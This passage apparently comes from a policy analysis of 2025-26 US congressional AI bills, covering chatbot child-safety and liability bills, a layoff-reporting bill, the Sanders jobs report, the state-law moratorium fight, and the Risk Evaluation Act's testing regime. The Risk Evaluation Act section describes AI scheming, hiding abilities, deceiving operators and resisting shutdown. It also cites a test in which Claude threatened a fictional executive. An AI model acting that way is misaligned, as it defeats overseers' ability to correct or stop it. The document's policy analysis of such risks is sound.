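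The bill would also make it a federal crime for a company to offer a chatbot while knowing, or recklessly ignoring, that it might draw minors into sexual conduct or that it encourages suicide, self-injury or violence. The maximum fine would be $100,000 per offence. The US Attorney General and state attorneys general could also sue companies that broke the rules on accounts, disclosures and companions, but parents could not sue under the bill. States could still enforce any law at least as protective, which put the GUARD Act at odds with the White House's push for preemption.

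Senators narrowed the bill in committee. The version that the Judiciary Committee reported in May 2026, the U.S. Senate's *Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act of 2025* (2026), requires accounts and age checks only for companions, so an adult could use an ordinary chatbot without showing identification. To count as a companion, a chatbot must now simulate a sustained relationship, either by showing lasting affection or by presenting itself as a character or a sentient being. Senators also dropped the half-hourly reminders and limited the offence concerning suicide and violence to cases where the victim of the encouragement is a minor, but they raised the maximum fine for each offence to $250,000. Even this bill gained a clause about foreign rivals, which bars companies from hiring age-checking firms with close ties to countries such as China.

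The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* (2025), which Dick Durbin and Hawley introduced on 29 September, would let families themselves sue AI companies. The bill treats AI systems as products and defines them to include nearly any software that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions, whatever its size or purpose. The Transparency Coalition, one of the groups backing the bill, compared AI systems to car brakes and aspirin in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims to Sue AI Companies*.

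A developer would be liable if harm resulted from careless design, inadequate warnings, or a broken explicit promise about what the system would do. It would also be liable for harm from a defect that made the system unreasonably dangerous in foreseeable use, even if it had taken every possible care. Harm includes death, injury, financial loss and mental anguish. A company that merely uses someone else's system would usually not be liable, unless it had substantially altered or deliberately misused the system, or the developer could not pay.

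Individuals, groups of victims, and state or federal attorneys general could sue. Several clauses help young users in particular. A court would presume that a danger was not obvious to anyone under 18, and the four-year limit on bringing a case would not run while the victim was a minor. The law would also cover harm that happened before it passed, so parents whose children had already died could sue under it. A developer could not use its terms of service to make customers waive these rights.

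The sponsors' motives closely match the near-term and populist reading. Their findings mention teenagers who died after chatbots exploited them, and Durbin complained of "greedy tech companies" in *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, from Senator Hawley's office.

But the liability rules might reach further than the sponsors intended. They define a product's design to include "unexpected skills or behaviors", so a company could not easily excuse itself by saying it never intended what its model did. If a model escaped its operators' control and shut down a hospital, the hospital could sue. The threat of such lawsuits might make developers more careful about loss of control in general. It would do much less to prevent extinction, since a lawsuit requires a surviving plaintiff and a defendant able to pay damages.

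### Layoff reports and the 97 million jobs

Hawley and Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced their layoffs bill, the U.S. Senate's *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (2025), on 5 November. It would require publicly traded companies and federal agencies to report to the Department of Labor every quarter, but it would not stop any employer from replacing workers. The reports would cover how many people they had laid off, hired or begun retraining for reasons "substantially due" to AI, and how many vacant posts they had decided not to fill. The department would publish the results and decide which privately held companies should report too.

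The sponsors included no penalty for failing to report. They also left employers to judge what counts as "substantially due", so a company worried about bad publicity can easily avoid reporting. In a statement from Senator Warner's office (2025), Hawley justified the bill with a forecast that AI could push unemployment to 10 to 20 percent within five years. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had given the same range in May.

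Bernie Sanders also used Amodei's forecast, but he wanted a number for lost jobs. As the senior minority member of the Senate committee for health, education, labour and pensions (HELP), he directed aides to produce one. *The Big Tech Oligarchs’ War Against Workers* (Senate HELP Committee Minority Staff, 2025) came out on 6 October and put the loss at 97 million American jobs within ten years.

The staff took 15,638 tasks in 774 occupations from O*NET, a catalogue that breaks occupations down into tasks. They asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 whether AI and machines could take over each task fully, partly, only with a human involved, or not at all in the next decade. They combined the answers into a score for each occupation, counting core tasks twice as much as supplemental ones, and converted the score into a percentage of workers displaced. They multiplied that percentage by the number of people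 in the occupation in 2023 and added up the results. For fast food and counter workers, the result was 89 percent of about 3.7 million people, or 3.3 million lost jobs. The figure was 64 percent for accountants and 40 percent for registered nurses.

Critics attacked nearly every step. *Bernie Sanders' Worker Dystopia* (2025), from ITIF, a think tank that favours rapid adoption of technology, questioned what ChatGPT could know about the matter. It also accused the staff of assuming that simple tasks are the easiest to automate, but the staff describe asking the model about automation directly. That method is still weak, because a language model has no evidence from the next decade and its answers will tend to repeat forecasts that people have already written.

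The staff's step from tasks to jobs is even weaker. The newsletter Faster, Please! objected that automating a task is not the same as eliminating a job, because the worker may spend the time on something else or produce more. It also called the conversion from scores to workers, which the staff do not explain, "fuzzy". If AI can do half of a nurse's tasks, a hospital might employ half as many nurses, or the same number with more time for patients. The outcome depends heavily on what patients want and what the hospital can afford, which the staff's calculation leaves out.

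In *Senator Sanders' AI Report Ignores the Data on AI and Inequality*, Rinehart (2025) of the American Enterprise Institute makes the related point that a firm may keep its workers because the machine is too expensive. He adds that small changes in method can greatly change such estimates, and cites two earlier forecasts for AI that came out at 47 and 9 percent. His argument about turnover is weaker. Between 4 and 6 million American jobs end in an ordinary month, so he estimates that losing 100 million over a decade would be at most about a fifth of normal turnover. But most people who leave a job in normal times have quit or retired, and employers usually replace them, whereas the staff were trying to count jobs that nobody would be hired to fill.

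The report also had critics on the left. *The Real AI Threat Is the Bubble, Not the Apocalypse*, from the LPE Project, a network of legal scholars, complained that Sanders was repeating the AI industry's hype. The charge is awkward for a report with "Big Tech Oligarchs" in its title, but it is fair, since many of the report's forecasts come from executives such as Amodei and Elon Musk. The staff admitted that no one knows what will happen and called their estimate "one potential future", but the headline on the first page was less cautious.

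The report's remedies include a 32-hour working week with no loss of pay, a tax on robots, seats for workers on company boards and stronger unions. None of these would require AI systems to be tested or delay their release. Sanders had said that summer that experts worried about losing control of AI, but neither the report's summary nor its recommendations mention that worry. Superintelligence appears once in a table of companies that are laying people off. The staff quoted Meta's statement about superintelligence, which said that its systems had begun to improve themselves, as evidence about employment.

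### The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act

Hawley introduced S. 2938, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025), with Richard Blumenthal as cosponsor, on the same day as the AI LEAD Act. It is the only bill in the tally under catastrophic risk, and the clearest example from 2025 of a single bill combining different concerns. A sentence near its start lists risks to national security, public safety, competitiveness, civil liberties and labour markets, and also describes AI advancing towards human-level abilities in almost every domain.

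The bill applies to any "advanced artificial intelligence system", which it defines as one trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Ten thousand chips that each perform a thousand trillion (10^15) operations a second would take nearly four months to perform that many. The Secretary of Energy could propose a different definition, but it would take effect only if Congress passed a joint resolution approving it. This would make it hard to keep the definition up to date, since developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing. The threshold also excludes small, cheap systems, even if they harm teenagers or replace many clerks.

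The bill separately defines "artificial superintelligence" in three parts. The system can work on its own for long periods towards broad goals. It can match or exceed people at most mental tasks. It may also be able to alter itself in ways that could plausibly get around human control, "posing substantial and unprecedented risks to humanity". An AI that could easily be modified to do all this also counts. The second part sets a lower bar than many people do for superintelligence, because matching human ability is enough, which is closer to the usual meaning of AGI. The third part includes danger to humanity in the definition, so a safe system would not count as superintelligence under this bill.

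The most important list in the bill covers five kinds of "adverse AI incidents", because the Energy Department would have to collect data on how likely each advanced system is to cause one. An attempt at any of the five also counts. Some are much easier to test for than others.

| Adverse AI incident | What a tester could do |
|---|---|
| Loss-of-control scenario | Give the model rules and a goal, and see whether it breaks the rules or resists being shut down |
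| Weaponisation by a foreign adversary or terrorist group | Measure how much the model helps someone trying to build a weapon |
| Threat to critical infrastructure | Set the model to attack a simulated power grid |
| Scheming behaviour | Look for signs that the model hides its abilities or deceives its operators |
| Significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition and healthy labour markets | Measure which tasks the model can do, and guess what people would use it for |

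The sponsors define loss of control very broadly, to include a system that subverts shutdown mechanisms, pursues goals its designers did not intend, or simply acts contrary to its instructions. Read literally, the definition covers a chatbot that writes 300 words when told to write 200, as well as one that discusses suicide methods with a teenager against its developer's rules. The bill never mentions children, though, which is odd because its sponsor had chaired the hearing with their parents less than two weeks earlier.

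The Energy Department would have to set up a testing programme, much of it classified, within 90 days of the bill becoming law. Teams of experts would try to make the models misbehave, using methods at least as good as those real attackers might use. The department would report the results to each developer and recommend ways to contain dangerous systems. It would also help Congress judge whether AI could reach superintelligence, escape human control or threaten humanity's existence. If superintelligence looked likely, the Republican senator's bill would require the department to propose ways to prevent or manage it, "including potential nationalization".

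Every developer of an advanced system would have to take part and, if the department asked, hand over the code, the training data and the weights (the numbers a model learns in training, which largely determine what it does). Nobody could release such a system without complying. Violators would be fined at least $1 million a day, with no upper limit. Within 360 days the department would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, which could include licences, monitoring of computer hardware and a new agency. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

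#### Would the clauses on jobs and liberties change the tests?

On paper, the department must collect data on every kind of adverse incident, including damage to labour markets and civil liberties. In practice, it is hard to see what the testers would do about labour markets. They can set up a situation to see whether a model resists shutdown, much as Anthropic did when Claude threatened the fictional executive, but they can't observe the erosion of the labour market in a laboratory, because it depends on prices, laws and the decisions of thousands of employers. Testers could check which tasks a model performs well, which would be better than asking GPT-4.1 to guess, but like Sanders's staff they would still have difficulty working out the effect on jobs.

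Harm to civil liberties is also hard to test for. Police could use a model that recognises faces well to find a missing child or to track protesters, and its score on a recognition test would be the same. The sponsors also joined civil liberties, competition and labour markets with "and", so a lawyer could argue that an incident must damage all three to count.

The rest of the programme is clearly about catastrophic risk. The sponsors' list of behaviours for the department to summarise for Congress covers weapons, self-replication, scheming, autonomous decisions and AI that develops AI. Jobs and liberties reappear only in the instructions for the permanent plan, which require the department to assess threats to them alongside existential risk. The two clauses would therefore probably add material to a report but make little difference to the tests. A committee could remove them and leave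 the programme almost unchanged, whereas removing loss of control, scheming and superintelligence would mean writing a different bill.

This is the best evidence in any 2025 text that the extinction argument had reached the people who draft laws. It also suggests that adding other causes to a bill need not obscure what it does, at least when they take up only a few lines and the main provisions address catastrophic risk. If the bill became law, however, an Energy Secretary with little interest in superintelligence could spend the budget on studies of the job market and plausibly claim to be obeying it.

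On the day he introduced the bill, Hawley wrote on X that Congress could not let American jobs "take a back seat to AI", according to Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI*. He did not present the bill as a defence against extinction, and his message alone would have suggested something like the layoffs bill. Hawley may have cared about jobs, with the rest of the bill coming from aides or outside advisers. Or he may have been worried about superintelligence and thought that jobs would get a better hearing. The bill's text and his message are consistent with both explanations.

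#### What supporters and critics made of it

*The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), a post by the governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), called the bill "an exciting step". Yudkowsky and Soares lead MIRI, and its team might have been expected to find the bill too weak. The team welcomed compulsory disclosure because it would let the government know what companies were building. They took the mention of nationalisation as a sign that the sponsors were serious about superintelligence, and thought that an annual plan would force Congress to keep returning to the subject.

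MIRI had two main complaints. The bill doesn't address how to stop other countries from building superintelligence, which would threaten everyone wherever it appeared. And the ban applies only when a developer releases a system, though a company might lose control of one it was still training or using internally. MIRI wanted developers to disclose their plans before training begins.

The bill may go a little further than MIRI said. It defines a developer to include someone who has taken steps to start a training run, and it requires developers to hand over material on request whether or not they have released the model. The Energy Secretary could arguably demand the details of an unfinished model, but would first have to know that it existed, and the bill doesn't require companies to disclose that.

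Reason, a libertarian magazine, described the bill's programme as testing and approval before release. It quoted Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation, who called the bill "a federally mandated veto point on the future of AI". The magazine argued that the bill would waste money on "bubble-wrapping" AI and set the United States back in the race with other countries.

That doesn't quite match the bill, which requires a developer to take part and hand over what the department requests, but not to pass any test. No clause lets the department forbid a release because a model did badly, so a developer that cooperated could still sell a system that schemed in every trial. Ball's point is stronger as a prediction. The sponsors never define "participate", so the department might hold up a release by requesting more data or by not finishing its tests. The permanent plan could well recommend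 a licence that developers would need before release.

The two reviews treated the bundled clauses differently. MIRI's list of what the department would test for includes loss of control, weapons, infrastructure and scheming, but omits liberties and labour markets. Reason quoted the passage on those two subjects in full, then argued that Hawley was wrong about jobs because AI was unlikely to replace many workers soon. The clauses that a sympathetic reviewer could leave out gave an opponent an easier target than superintelligence. Two reviews are too few to generalise from, but campaigners might overlook this drawback of bundling.

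### Which bills gained support

Of the bills described here, only the GUARD Act attracted much support from other senators.

| Proposal | Lead sponsor | Cosponsors | Furthest point reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| GUARD Act | Hawley | 5 at introduction, 11 by December 2025, 19 by May 2026 | Approved by the Judiciary Committee, on the Senate's calendar |
| AI LEAD Act | Durbin | 1 at introduction | Judiciary Committee |
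| AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act | Hawley | 1 | HELP Committee |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) | Hawley | 1 at introduction | Commerce Committee |
| AGI Safety Act | Krishnamoorthi | None | Announced in June 2025, no text by December |

*Hawley Bill to Protect Children from AI Chatbots Gains New Cosponsors* (2025), from Senator Hawley's office, counts seven senators who joined the GUARD Act's backers within about six weeks, though one of them, Mark Kelly, had been a cosponsor from the start. The eventual 19 backers included 13 Democrats and six Republicans. One of the Republicans was Pete Ricketts, whom the list of 21 members classed as concerned only or mostly with China. The Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously on 30 April 2026 while parents of children who had died or harmed themselves looked on, according to *Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots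 Passes Committee* (2026), also from Hawley's office.

The other bills stalled. PolicySoup's *AI LEAD Act* page shows the liability bill still waiting in the same committee. The American Action Forum's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy Tracker* lists one cosponsor for the layoffs bill and four for Jim Banks's bill on forecasting AI's effects on the workforce. In 2026 Warner sponsored a milder bill, under which companies would share data on AI and work voluntarily. S. 2938 was still a proposal in the copy collected in February 2026 for AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws.

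Committee assignments and the scope of the bills may explain why S. 2938 drew fewer cosponsors, so the difference does not prove that senators cared about children and not about loss of control. Hawley and Blumenthal led both bills, and S. 2938 had a month's head start. But the children's bill went to Judiciary, Hawley and Durbin's committee, which had heard the parents' testimony. S. 2938 went to Commerce, whose chair, Ted Cruz, wanted fewer rules for the industry, and senators may avoid cosponsoring a bill that looks certain to die. S. 2938 would also have gone much further, by opening the most valuable secrets of the largest AI companies to the government.

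The AI LEAD Act also did not advance, although it went to the friendlier committee and child-safety groups such as Fairplay endorsed it. Child protection was evidently not enough to advance a bill that would also expose every AI developer to lawsuits. The GUARD Act's requirements were narrower, and its sponsors narrowed them further as the bill progressed.

Two House Democrats made proposals that dealt only with dangerous AI. Raja Krishnamoorthi's AGI Safety Act, meant to keep AGI to human values and the law, would have been the most direct, but Transformer quoted him at the June hearing as saying only that he was "working on" it. The LessWrong post *You get to help the AGI Safety Act in Congress* urged readers to write to members and suggest clauses. One commenter replied that without a text, it was impossible to tell whether the law would be any good. Steptoe's list from six months later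 has no entry for it.

Representative Brad Sherman got further, with help from Soares. His office's *The AI Research and Threat Assessment Act* presents a bill that deals only with the chance that AI becomes a "creature" with its own objectives, not with AI as a tool in human hands. The bill would fund research through the National Institute of Standards and Technology on how to detect and prevent ambition, self-preservation and self-replication in AI systems. Sherman thought a few million dollars would be enough to start. The bill is more plainly about the extinction argument than S. 2938 and requires far less of the industry. Companies would not have to submit to a test, disclose anything or delay a release.

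## What Congress voted for and what became law

None of the bills by Hawley, Durbin, Krishnamoorthi or Sherman reached a vote of the full House or Senate in 2025. The AI question every senator did vote on was whether states could keep enforcing their own AI laws. Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'* counted nearly 100 such laws in force and nearly 1,000 more under consideration. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025) reported that stopping state AI laws was the top priority of Microsoft, Meta and other large technology companies.

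### The ten-year ban

Adam Thierer, who thought competition with China was Congress's main concern, proposed a moratorium on state AI laws in 2024, according to AP's *How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban* (2025). In May 2025 Republicans on the House Energy and Commerce Committee put one into the budget bill. It would have barred states for ten years from enforcing any law, existing or new, "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models. Speaker Mike Johnson considered the moratorium vital to national security, Caldwell reported in *Speaker Johnson, Marjorie Taylor Greene at Loggerheads on Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2025).

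On 21 May, 77 advocacy groups wrote to congressional leaders to oppose the ban. Common Sense Media (2025), which campaigns on children and media, led them with Encode AI, Fairplay and the Young People's Alliance. The groups wrote that AI companies would get "no rules, no accountability, and total control", and said they knew what this would mean for children. Their examples of state laws that the ban would block covered sexualised AI companions, social media algorithms and whistleblower protection. Of these, only whistleblower protection has much to do with catastrophic risk.

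The House passed the budget bill the next day by a single vote, and at least one member who voted for it did not know it contained the ban. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, admitted in June that she had not read the clause, on pages 278 and 279, and promised to vote against the bill if it came back unchanged. According to FOX 10 Phoenix's *MTG says again she will oppose Trump's Big Beautiful Bill* (2025), she also claimed that no other lawmaker had mentioned the clause before she did. The House vote is therefore very weak evidence of what members thought about AI.

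In the Senate, the ban faced the Byrd rule, which keeps provisions that have little to do with the budget out of reconciliation bills. To get around the rule, Ted Cruz's Commerce Committee created a $500 million fund for AI infrastructure that only states that did not regulate AI for ten years could draw on. The Senate parliamentarian, Elizabeth MacDonough, allowed this, according to The Daily Signal's *'Big, Beautiful Bill' Could Be Killed by This Under-the-Radar Disagreement*. But campaigners warned that a state that regulated AI might lose its share of the whole $42 billion federal broadband programme, according to Axios' *How advocates killed the AI moratorium* (2025). This gave even governors with no strong views on AI a reason to object.

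Seventeen Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general from both parties opposed the ban, according to The Dispatch's *GOP Lawmakers Wage Tug-of-War Over AI Regulation*. So did a group of parents whose children had died after harm online. One of them, Megan Garcia, the mother of Sewell Setzer, calls the ban "a license to develop and market dangerous products with impunity" in PBS's *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*.

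### A deal that lasted a day

Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, the loudest Republican opponent in the Senate, agreed a compromise with Cruz on Sunday 29 June. The pause would last five years instead of ten, and states could keep laws on children's online safety, deceptive business practices and the unauthorised use of a person's name, image or likeness. She accepted partly because she thought Cruz would then be more likely to advance her Kids Online Safety Act, a bill on social media, according to Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?*, which cites Politico.

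The exemptions covered only laws that put no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems (Goodwin, *Federal AI Moratorium Dies on the Vine*, 2025). Tennessee had passed its ELVIS Act because AI tools could copy a performer's voice and likeness, so most of that law's burden falls on AI by design. A company could have argued in court that the ELVIS Act, or a law written for companion chatbots, failed the test. The exemptions might therefore have protected old laws that happened to affect AI, but not the new ones that Blackburn wanted to save.

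Lawyers at LawAI, a think tank, published an analysis of this problem on Sunday night. On Monday more than 130 organisations told the Senate's leaders in a letter that the wording gave "Big Tech a clear path to challenge nearly any state law in court". Steve Bannon and another conservative activist, Mike Davis, reportedly called Blackburn's office.

By Monday night Blackburn had abandoned the deal. In a statement reproduced in *US Senate Drops Proposed Moratorium on State AI Laws in Budget Vote* (Hendrix, 2025), she warned that the clause could let Big Tech go on exploiting "kids, creators, and conservatives". She argued that Congress should not block state AI laws until it had passed the Kids Online Safety Act and a privacy law. She then joined fellow Republican Susan Collins and Democrats Maria Cantwell and Ed Markey in proposing to strike the whole moratorium. Early on Tuesday 1 July,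 during an all-night session, senators voted 99 to 1 to strike it, with even Cruz in favour.

The rest of the budget bill passed the Senate 51 to 50. Transformer noted that it also directed the government to start work on "self-improving artificial intelligence models for science and engineering". Many people who fear extinction consider self-improvement the most dangerous ability an AI system could have, but the clause doesn't seem to have hindered the bill's passage.

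### The reasons people gave

The moratorium's opponents agreed on little else. The Senate Commerce Committee's *10 Organizations, 10 Different Reasons to Oppose the 10-Year AI Moratorium* reflects this in its title. In *Why the AI Moratorium's Defeat May Signal a New Political Era*, from the AI Now Institute, a critic of the industry, co-director Amba Kak said it was "easy for all of us to agree on what we don't want" and harder to say what the groups did want.

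| Reason | Who gave it | Their complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Children | Blackburn; bereaved parents; Angela Paxton, a Texas state senator | States had protected children and Congress had not. Paxton told Woolf that nobody should "beta-test on our kids" |
| Artists | Blackburn; musicians' groups | Tennessee might lose its law against AI copies of performers |
| States' rights | Greene; Republican governors | Washington was taking a power that belonged to the states |
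| Jobs | Greene; Hawley, to The Dispatch | AI could replace accountants, lawyers, truck drivers and factory workers |
| Big Tech | Blackburn; Davis, quoted by AP | The ban was an "AI amnesty" for monopolists |
| Superintelligence | Hardly anyone | Greene came closest, when she said nobody knew what AI could do in ten years |

The blogger thezvi, who worries most about extinction, writes in *AI Moratorium Stripped From BBB* that people in the debate hardly ever voiced that concern, with the exception of the podcaster Joe Rogan. Thezvi adds that it presumably had a large influence in the background.

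Greene's remark about Skynet, the killer computer, was a complaint about property rights. She objected that the government might seize people's land "to link the future Skynet", and said this was not very Republican. Her more serious point was that nobody could predict AI's abilities ten years ahead, so tying the states' hands was "potentially dangerous". That argument could reflect fear of superintelligence or fear for factory jobs, and Greene had those jobs in mind too. Unemployment in her district was 2.8 percent, and she thought AI could push it to one of the highest rates in the country. The Markup's *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from big beautiful bill* (2025) quotes her writing after the Senate vote that "humans are safe for now".

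Some of the organisers cared about catastrophic risk. Encode AI and Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a group that lobbies for AI safeguards, were among the four names at the top of the June letter. The Future of Life Institute, which grades AI companies on how they handle existential dangers, also signed. But they signed alongside parents' groups, musicians and campaigners against sex trafficking, and the letter dealt with children, artists and consumers. It did not mention any signatory's fear of losing control of AI. The letter is good evidence of what campaigners thought would persuade senators, but not of what worried the campaigners most.

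Blackburn's deal comes closer to testing the two readings. She accepted an offer that, as she understood it, would save state laws on children and artists but suspend most other state laws on AI, including any on frontier models. She gave it up about a day later, and only when she learned that it might not save the children's laws. Transformer concluded that the outcome was more a victory for opponents of the technology industry than for AI safety, even though safety groups deserved much of the credit. Its writer guessed that a moratorium limited to laws like SB 1047, a California bill on extreme risks, would have passed. No such vote took place, and Blackburn was only one senator, with a children's bill of her own to protect, but the order of events supports the guess.

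### How much 99 votes can tell us

The 99 votes for Blackburn's amendment overstate how much senators agreed about state AI laws. According to Neil Chilson, an AI policy analyst whom thezvi quotes, Republican leaders staged the vote after Blackburn's change of mind threw their side into chaos just before the vote on the entire budget bill. He says they wanted all 100 senators to vote for her amendment, to reunite the party and signal that this "wasn't the real count". Thezvi had previously assumed that senators abandoned the moratorium once it was losing and they had political cover. On either account, many of the 99 had been willing to accept the moratorium a few hours earlier.

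Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, cast the only vote against removing the moratorium, and his reason is unclear. According to thezvi, he was voting against every amendment on principle, and Chilson says he had hardly been involved. But Tillis told The Dispatch that a patchwork of state laws would slow American companies down while China's government pushed ahead, which is a good reason to want the moratorium.

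It would be more useful to know how many Republicans would have voted to strike the ban if their leaders had fought to keep it. All 47 Democrats and independents opposed the ban, so four Republicans were enough for a majority. Woolf names Hawley, Rand Paul and Ron Johnson as rebels, and Blackburn would have been the fourth. A reporter quoted by thezvi counted only three likely Republican opponents on Monday night, while Davis insisted that there were more. The real margin may therefore have been a vote or two, and Blackburn's may have been the deciding vote.

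If so, the motives of a handful of Republicans matter much more than those of the other senators. Jackson (2025), in *Developing or Using Artificial Intelligence*, supposes that a survey might find 99 different reasons for the 99 votes. Most of those reasons would matter little. Among the handful, Hawley talked about jobs and Blackburn about children, artists and conservatives.

The defeat also weighs against the strong version of the China explanation, in which members drop safeguards when told that safeguards help China. Supporters of the ban made that argument for weeks. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick argued that American companies needed the ban to develop military technology, and Cruz said on the Senate floor that China would be pleased to see it fail. The Republicans who opposed it still cared about China. Daniel Cochrane of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank that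 wanted the ban removed, told AP that everyone in the movement agreed on beating China and that they had "different prescriptions for doing so".

### Preemption and the children's bills

Cruz told reporters in July that the moratorium would "absolutely" come back. In November preemption was still a top priority for the industry and the White House, according to the Center for American Progress (2025), a left-leaning think tank. Trump asked Congress for a single federal standard, either in the defence bill or in a separate one. House leaders pushed for the defence bill, which Congress passes every year and members are reluctant to vote down.

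Meanwhile, the House Energy and Commerce Committee, where the moratorium had begun, announced a hearing on 19 child-safety bills, some of which parents had waited years for. In *Don't Let Big Tech Hold America's Kids Hostage*, Toscano and Hayden (2025) suspect that Republican leaders were offering the bills so that child-safety advocates would stop opposing preemption. They cite a Politico Pro report that Capitol insiders widely believed this.

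This is second-hand evidence about what unnamed people believed. Toscano and Hayden work for the Institute for Family Studies, which was campaigning against preemption at the time, and they quote no leader confirming the offer. The timing and weakness of the offer do fit their account. The House version of the Kids Online Safety Act lacked the Senate version's "duty of care", which would have required social media companies to consider children's wellbeing when designing their platforms. Blackburn, who had spent years on the Senate version, said the House text would not make companies put children's safety before profit.

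Toscano and Hayden thought the package was not worth giving up state laws for, but wrote that a narrow form of preemption might be appropriate in a separate bill. That should worry anyone who relies on child-safety groups to defend state laws on frontier AI, because a narrow preemption clause could override those laws while sparing every law that protects children.

Advocacy groups kept up their opposition, and Republican leaders left preemption out of the defence bill. Within hours, the groups heard that Trump was considering an executive order instead. On 5 December, 22 of them asked him not to sign it, in a letter that the Institute for Family Studies published in *Mr. President, It's Time to Put Kids First in AI Policy* (2025). They wrote about grieving parents who blamed Big Tech's products for their children's deaths, and asked for a federal standard that would leave states free to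 legislate on "future threats". That phrase is broad enough to include superintelligence, and Encode AI was among the signatories, but the letter does not elaborate.

Trump signed the order on 11 December, with Cruz present. A president cannot repeal a state law, so the order relied on lawsuits and federal funding. According to Lau and colleagues, it told the Commerce Department to restrict some federal broadband funds for states with "onerous" AI laws, and told other agencies to consider withholding grants. Cruz had tried to put much the same funding condition in the budget bill. Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, and California's Democratic governor, Gavin Newsom, both attacked the order, and the American Civil Liberties Union pointed out that Congress had by then twice refused to override the states.

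Sacks's promise to spare child-safety laws was the third such concession in six months. Cruz had exempted those laws in June, and House leaders had reportedly offered a package of child-safety measures in November. Nobody on their side seems to have offered anything to people worried about superintelligence. These politicians and officials had good reason to work out which objection could defeat them, and each time they tried to address child safety. This is some of the best evidence that Congress's concern rested on children, jobs and Big Tech rather than on extinction.

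The children's bills kept advancing after the supposed bargain ended. The House subcommittee approved 18 of them in December, 16 by voice vote. Democrats opposed the other two, the Kids Online Safety Act and a children's privacy bill, largely because they would override stronger state laws. Preemption could therefore divide the parties even on bills to protect children, and Republicans brought it back in 2026.

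### A law on deepfakes

The Take It Down Act is the clearest case of a 2025 law addressing a near-term harm. It was the only bill in the tally of measures on minors and deepfakes that Trump signed. The act criminalizes publishing intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI, and requires online platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a complaint. It protects adults as well as children.

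The act had wide support in both parties and the endorsement of Melania Trump, and it passed within the first five months of the year. Chris MacKenzie of ARI described it to Woolf as "pretty unobjectionably good", but added that such laws take several tries. Few people would defend publishing fake pornography of a classmate, and the law leaves companies free to build whatever models they like. Its success is therefore weak evidence of how bills that would cost the industry more will fare, whichever danger they address.

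In the announcement of the letter from 77 groups, James Steyer, the head of Common Sense Media, complained that Congress had passed only one "AI safety law", presumably meaning the law on deepfakes. Someone at MIRI would be unlikely to use the phrase for that law.

### The defence bill as the usual route

Worries about more advanced AI entered law through defence legislation, which was already the usual route for AI provisions. *Exploring AI legislation in Congress with AGORA* (Narayanan and Subbu Rathinam, 2025) covers 147 AI-related texts that Congress enacted between January 2020 and March 2025. The texts come from AGORA, a database of AI laws, and each is either an entire law or one section of a longer one. Of the 147, 111 (76 percent) came from annual defence acts.

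The figure exaggerates the military's share somewhat, because a defence act with 30 sections on AI counts 30 times and a short law devoted to AI counts once. But it does show that a member who wants an AI provision enacted would be wise to put it in the defence act. The act for fiscal year 2026, which Trump signed on 18 December 2025, has 37 sections related to AI, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *AGORA AI Governance Tracker Roundup 4*.

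Most of the 147 texts require little of AI developers. Narayanan and Subbu Rathinam found in the second part of their analysis that Congress mainly ordered studies and evaluations, funded research and training, and brought officials together. It rarely set requirements for AI systems. Security was the risk it addressed most often, followed by reliability and safety. The safety label is too broad to measure concern about catastrophic risk, since it covers both AI-aided biological attacks and military vehicles that must steer themselves without GPS.

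### Section 1535: the Pentagon plans for AGI

The 2026 defence act continued this habit of ordering studies, but on a less usual subject. Section 1535 told the Secretary of Defense to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026. The Deputy Secretary and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead it, and the members include the second-in-command of each armed service. The full text, in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), gives them six tasks:

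- write a policy for evaluating, adopting and governing AI systems more advanced than any that exist, including AGI, and for reducing their risks;
- forecast which models, chips and other technologies could lead to AGI;
- assess how adversaries may use AI and whether they are pursuing AGI;
- study what advanced AI would do to the military's own operations;
- draw up a strategy for adopting and overseeing it, with guardrails, resources and measurable goals;
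- find ways to defend against adversaries who use advanced AI, including AGI.

The committee must meet at least every three months and report to Congress by 31 January 2027. The Pentagon must publish the unclassified part of the report. The section expires at the end of 2027.

Congress had ordered some of the most senior officers in the country to prepare for machines as capable as people. But the terms "loss of control," "superintelligence" and "extinction" don't appear in the section. The closest passage is in the fifth task, which requires the strategy to consider "the capability for humans to override artificial intelligence" and keep "appropriate human decision making" as far as practical. The drafters listed the override clause among the effects on commanders, so they were probably thinking about the chain of command. A system that resists being shut down would also defeat a commander's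 override, so officials could study that danger under this clause or under the general duty to reduce risks, but the section doesn't require them to.

The drafters also left AGI undefined. An earlier version of the bill described it as AI with the potential to match or exceed human intelligence "across most cognitive tasks", as Kraus (2026) notes in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*. Without a definition, officials can more easily decide that AGI is either already here or too remote to bother with. Unlike S. 2938, the Hawley and Blumenthal bill on testing, section 1535 applies only to the Pentagon and requires nothing of AI companies.

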